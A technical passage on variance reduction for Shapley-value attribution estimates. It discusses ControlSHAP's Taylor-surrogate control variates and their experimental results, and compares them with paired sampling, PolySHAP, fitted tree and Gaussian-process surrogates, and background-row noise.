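In practice, the coefficient has to be estimated from the draws. For permutation sampling, the sample covariance of the gains is enough. KernelSHAP is harder because each estimate comes from a whole regression. Goldwasser and Hooker tried three approaches. Two of them, resampling the coalitions and using the standard least-squares variance formula, gave nearly identical results. The third, splitting the coalitions into 20 groups and comparing the groups' estimates, was unreliable and sometimes made the corrected attributions noisier than the originals.

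KernelSHAP's attributions sum to the required total by construction, but the corrected attributions may not. Each feature has its own coefficient, so the corrections don't necessarily sum to zero.

### The ControlSHAP experiments

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method, ControlSHAP, on a simulated dataset with ten correlated features and on four public ones: Portuguese bank marketing, breast cancer subtypes, census income and German credit. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, so they were smooth and had usable second derivatives.

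The experiments covered 40 test inputs for each dataset and model. Each input was explained 50 times, with 1,000 sampled coalitions per estimate. KernelSHAP used ten background draws per coalition, and permutation sampling used one. The control variate was the quadratic surrogate for marginal sampling and the first-order expansion with its Gaussian formula for conditional sampling.

The table shows how much the variance fell with KernelSHAP. Each figure is the median over the five features with the largest attributions, averaged over the inputs:

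| Model | Sampling | Simulated | Bank | Breast cancer | Census | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Marginal | 24% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | Conditional | 51% | 69% | 94% | 59% | 87% |
| Neural network | Marginal | 22% | 25% | 86% | −1% | 80% |
| Neural network | Conditional | 51% | 40% | 92% | 51% | 87% |
| Random forest | Marginal | 37% | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
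| Random forest | Conditional | 54% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 22% |

With marginal sampling, the benefit of the correction ranges from large to negligible. For logistic regression on German credit, it reduced noise as much as sampling about 17 times as many coalitions would, but on the census data it was equivalent to sampling only 3% more. The −1% figure is inconsistent with Goldwasser and Hooker's statement that ControlSHAP reduces variability "in every setting", but it is best read as zero because a variance estimated from 50 repeats has a standard error of about 20%.

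With permutation sampling, the marginal figures were 10% to 83% for logistic regression, 4% to 76% for the networks and 4% to 31% for the forests. The conditional figures, in the same order, were 59% to 92%, 58% to 92% and 2% to 56%.

More stable attributions also gave more stable rankings. For the neural network on German credit, two runs of conditional KernelSHAP differed by about 60 rank changes without the correction and about 20 with it. Rank changes usually fell by less than variance did. For logistic regression on the bank data, the variance of marginal KernelSHAP fell by 84%, but its rank changes by only 43%.

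Goldwasser and Hooker blame the weaker results on the steepness of neural networks. That may explain the bank data, where the reduction was 84% for logistic regression and 25% for the network. It doesn't explain the simulated data, where the reductions were similarly small for both models (24% and 22%), or the census data, where the correction also failed for logistic regression. Something about those datasets must matter too, but the experiments don't identify it.

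The conditional results were usually better on these datasets, even though the surrogate was only linear. This may be because a quadratic surrogate can be very inaccurate at distant background rows, where a linear one gives less extreme values. Conditional sampling may also help by keeping the absent features closer to their actual values. The experiments changed the sampling and the surrogate together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

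Goldwasser and Hooker estimated the derivatives for the forests with finite differences. They attribute the weaker results to using a smooth surrogate for a model whose output changes in steps.

Users can check in advance whether the correction is worthwhile, because the draws that determine c also give an estimate of ρ, from which they can predict the reduction in sampling noise. The predicted reduction closely matched the observed one in the two dataset-model combinations that Goldwasser and Hooker plotted.

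### Paired sampling removes the same coalition noise

Paired sampling is a simpler way to reduce noise, and it needs no derivatives. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. In permutation sampling, this means using each random order together with its reverse. Ian Covert and Su-In Lee recommended paired sampling for KernelSHAP in 2020.

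Hu and Wang's two-gain formula for models with at most two-way interactions explains why pairing works so well. The quadratic surrogate is such a model, so a single pair gives its attribution with no coalition noise.

In the logistic example, the two possible pairs for feature 1 have average gains of 0.249 and 0.182 in f. Pairing reduces the variance to 7% of that from two independent draws. In q, both pairs average 0.029, which is the exact attribution, so the estimate for q has no error and the control variate correction is zero.

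In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved a more general result for KernelSHAP. Their method replaces KernelSHAP's linear regression with a polynomial one, which adds an input for each chosen group of features that equals 1 when the whole group is known and 0 otherwise. Each feature's attribution is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to. They showed that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same attributions as fitting a polynomial with all pairwise terms to the same coalitions, provided there are enough coalitions to determine that polynomial. This holds for any value function. It implies an earlier result by Michael Mayer and Mario Wüthrich (2025), that paired KernelSHAP is exact when there are only pairwise interactions.

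An identity helps to explain the equivalence. Write z_j for the input that is 1 if feature j is known and 0 if it is absent. Then

z_j z_k = ½ (z_j + z_k) − ½ · [exactly one of j and k is known]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first part gives half of the pair's effect to each feature, as the Shapley rule requires. The bracket has the same value for a coalition and its complement, while every feature belongs to exactly one of the two. The bracket is therefore equally related to every feature and cannot favour one over another. It could only shift all the coefficients equally, and the fixed total rules that out.

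These results imply that with paired sampling and a marginal value function, ControlSHAP's quadratic control variate can remove only background noise, because the estimate for q has no coalition noise. In this setting, the correction has no effect if every coalition value is averaged over the full background or if there is only one reference.

Combining the control variate with paired sampling can leave more variance than using the control variate alone. In the logistic example, the control variate leaves 3% of the variance with independent draws and 7% with paired draws. Pairing cancels errors that are opposite for a coalition and its complement, but errors that are the same for both remain in full, while independent draws average them down. Goldwasser and Hooker say that ControlSHAP can be applied on top of paired sampling "for added benefit", but they didn't test the combination.

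The claim is more likely to hold for conditional sampling. The first-order surrogate is linear in the features, but its conditional value function can contain effects of three or more features, as in the earlier example where f = x₁ and three features were correlated. Paired sampling does not remove the noise from those effects, so there is still coalition noise for the correction to reduce.

Pairing also seems to help with more complex polynomials. Fumagalli and colleagues found that, with paired sampling, a polynomial with three-way terms gives the same attributions as one with four-way terms. They conjecture that every odd order gives the same result as the next even one. Hu and Wang's exact formulas have the same pattern. Their formula for models with three-way interactions also works for four-way ones. It uses gains only from coalitions that are almost empty or almost full, which comes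 to 40 gains per feature for a model with 20 features.

### When the background causes most of the noise

The usefulness of the control variate therefore depends on how much of the noise comes from the background. The two-feature model f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂, with explained point (2, 1) and its four background rows, shows that the share can be large. Feature 1's gain depends on the row and on whether the feature comes first or second:

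| Background row | Feature 1 first | Feature 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 6 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

If each draw uses a random order and one random background row, the gain has a variance of 10.75. Averaging every gain over all four rows would reduce this to 0.25, so about 98% of the variance comes from the choice of row.

Pairing an order with its reverse does little to reduce this noise. The average of two independent draws has a variance of 5.375, and pairing lowers it only to 5.25 when each order has its own random row. If both orders use the same row, the variance rises to 8.25, because an unusual row affects both gains. The control variate removes all the noise in this example because f is quadratic, so q equals f.

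The same point holds for a linear model. The gain from adding a feature doesn't depend on the coalition, so pairing has no coalition noise to remove, while the Taylor surrogate is exact and removes all the sampling noise.

ControlSHAP's experiments used one or ten background draws per coalition, so background noise was probably a large part of the total sampling noise. If so, the control variate would still reduce noise somewhat when used with pairing. A test of all four combinations (with and without pairing, with and without the control variate) would settle this.

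Using every background row for the same number of coalitions, and pairing each coalition with its complement on the same row, can also remove this noise. The surrogate's estimate is then again exact. This works for a background of 100 rows, but a budget of 1,000 coalitions can't cover 100,000 rows. The formula can use the means and covariances of all 100,000 rows with very little computation.

### Surrogates fitted to the sampled coalitions

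A surrogate doesn't have to come from derivatives. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a surrogate h to the sampled coalition values. They compute its exact attributions, then add a sampled estimate of the attributions of the difference v − h:

φ̃_j = φ_j(h) + φ̂_j(v − h)

This is a control variate with c fixed at 1, so the surrogate must match the size of the coalition values as well as their pattern. In the logistic example, the Taylor surrogate would remove only 10% of the variance with c = 1, compared with 97% at the best coefficient. Fitting a surrogate usually gives it about the right size.

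Using the same coalitions to fit and correct the surrogate makes the correction too small, because the fit has already reduced the errors on those coalitions. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts. For each part, they fit a surrogate to the other nine and use that part to correct it. This makes the estimates unbiased but takes more computation.

They compared the methods on eight datasets with 40 coalitions per feature, which is 800 for 20 features. The error is the total squared error of the attributions relative to their size:

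| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Tree surrogate | 0.00014 |

Leverage SHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples every coalition size equally often. The linear surrogate uses the same kind of regression and does no better than Leverage SHAP. Witter and colleagues prove that without the ten-part split, the surrogate's correction is exactly zero, because the regression already accounts for everything a linear surrogate can explain. A quadratic control variate is likewise redundant when paired sampling has already removed the pairwise noise.

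The tree surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees fitted with XGBoost, had an error 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. The explained models for the larger datasets were random forests, which suits a tree surrogate, but it also did well when the explained model was a neural network. On the Adult census data, its error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, though, it did worse than KernelSHAP.

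Fumagalli and colleagues compared polynomials with other methods on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features. With paired sampling, pairwise terms add nothing to KernelSHAP, so only three-way terms can improve on it. A polynomial with all the three-way terms was the most accurate method on five of the tabular datasets. It has 1,350 coefficients for 20 features but 171,801 for 101 features, far more than the largest budget of 20,000 coalitions. With that many features, the method can include only a few three-way terms, and the improvement was modest. Only the tree surrogate achieved comparable accuracy, and it again had an advantage on the tabular tasks because the models being explained were tree-based.

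*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which predicts every coalition's value together with its uncertainty. The method evaluates the coalition expected to be most informative about the attributions, updates the surrogate and repeats. It suits tasks with 8 to 101 players in which computing one coalition value may require retraining a whole model. Rundel and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods when few coalitions can be evaluated. A Taylor surrogate isn't available for retraining tasks, because they have no gradient with respect to the presence of a feature.

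*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the leading error of most of these methods is the variance of the weighted difference between v and a surrogate, divided by the number of draws. Even methods without an explicit surrogate have an implied one, which for KernelSHAP is the best linear fit to the coalition values. The paper's method uses a first batch of coalitions to decide which coalition sizes to draw more often, then chooses the surrogate to minimise this error directly.

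### Where a Taylor surrogate still has an advantage

Liu and colleagues say a practical surrogate must have attributions that are easy to compute and must be obtainable within the evaluation budget. They note that a surrogate can be fixed in advance when the structure of the problem is known, and that flexible fitted surrogates can be unstable with few draws. The quadratic surrogate meets both requirements because the formula gives its attributions and it needs no coalition values. ControlSHAP estimates only one coefficient per feature from the draws, whereas a polynomial with all pairwise terms needs 210 coefficients for 20 features, and a tree ensemble needs enough coalitions to learn the pattern.

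Paired KernelSHAP reduces that advantage, because it matches the pairwise polynomial without fitting it and can run with only d + 1 coalitions. A Taylor surrogate has a clear advantage only when the noise from sampling background rows matters. Polynomials, trees and Gaussian processes fitted to coalitions predict v(S) from the coalition alone, so they make the same prediction whichever background row was drawn. The Taylor surrogate takes the patched row as input, so its predictions can reflect how the model's output changes from row to row.

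The recent benchmarks do not test this advantage. Witter and colleagues used a single reference point for each explanation, so there was no noise from background sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues used a single reference for images and text, and an exact tree-based value function for tabular data. Neither benchmark included ControlSHAP.

The time needed to evaluate q also limits the method. With a few hundred features, one can compute the Hessian once, and each evaluation then takes only a matrix multiplication. For an image with 150,000 inputs, the Hessian is too large to store, so every patched row needs its own Hessian-vector product. That product takes several times as long as running the model on the row, so the correction would have to remove most of the variance to reduce noise more than extra draws would in the same time.

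ControlSHAP is most useful when the model is smooth and has at most a few hundred features, the background dataset is large, and each coalition is evaluated on only one or a few random background rows. With a small fixed background, paired sampling over all its rows is simpler and needs no derivatives. If there is enough compute to evaluate dozens of coalitions per feature, a tree surrogate or three-way polynomial can also remove noise from higher-order interactions, which a quadratic cannot represent.
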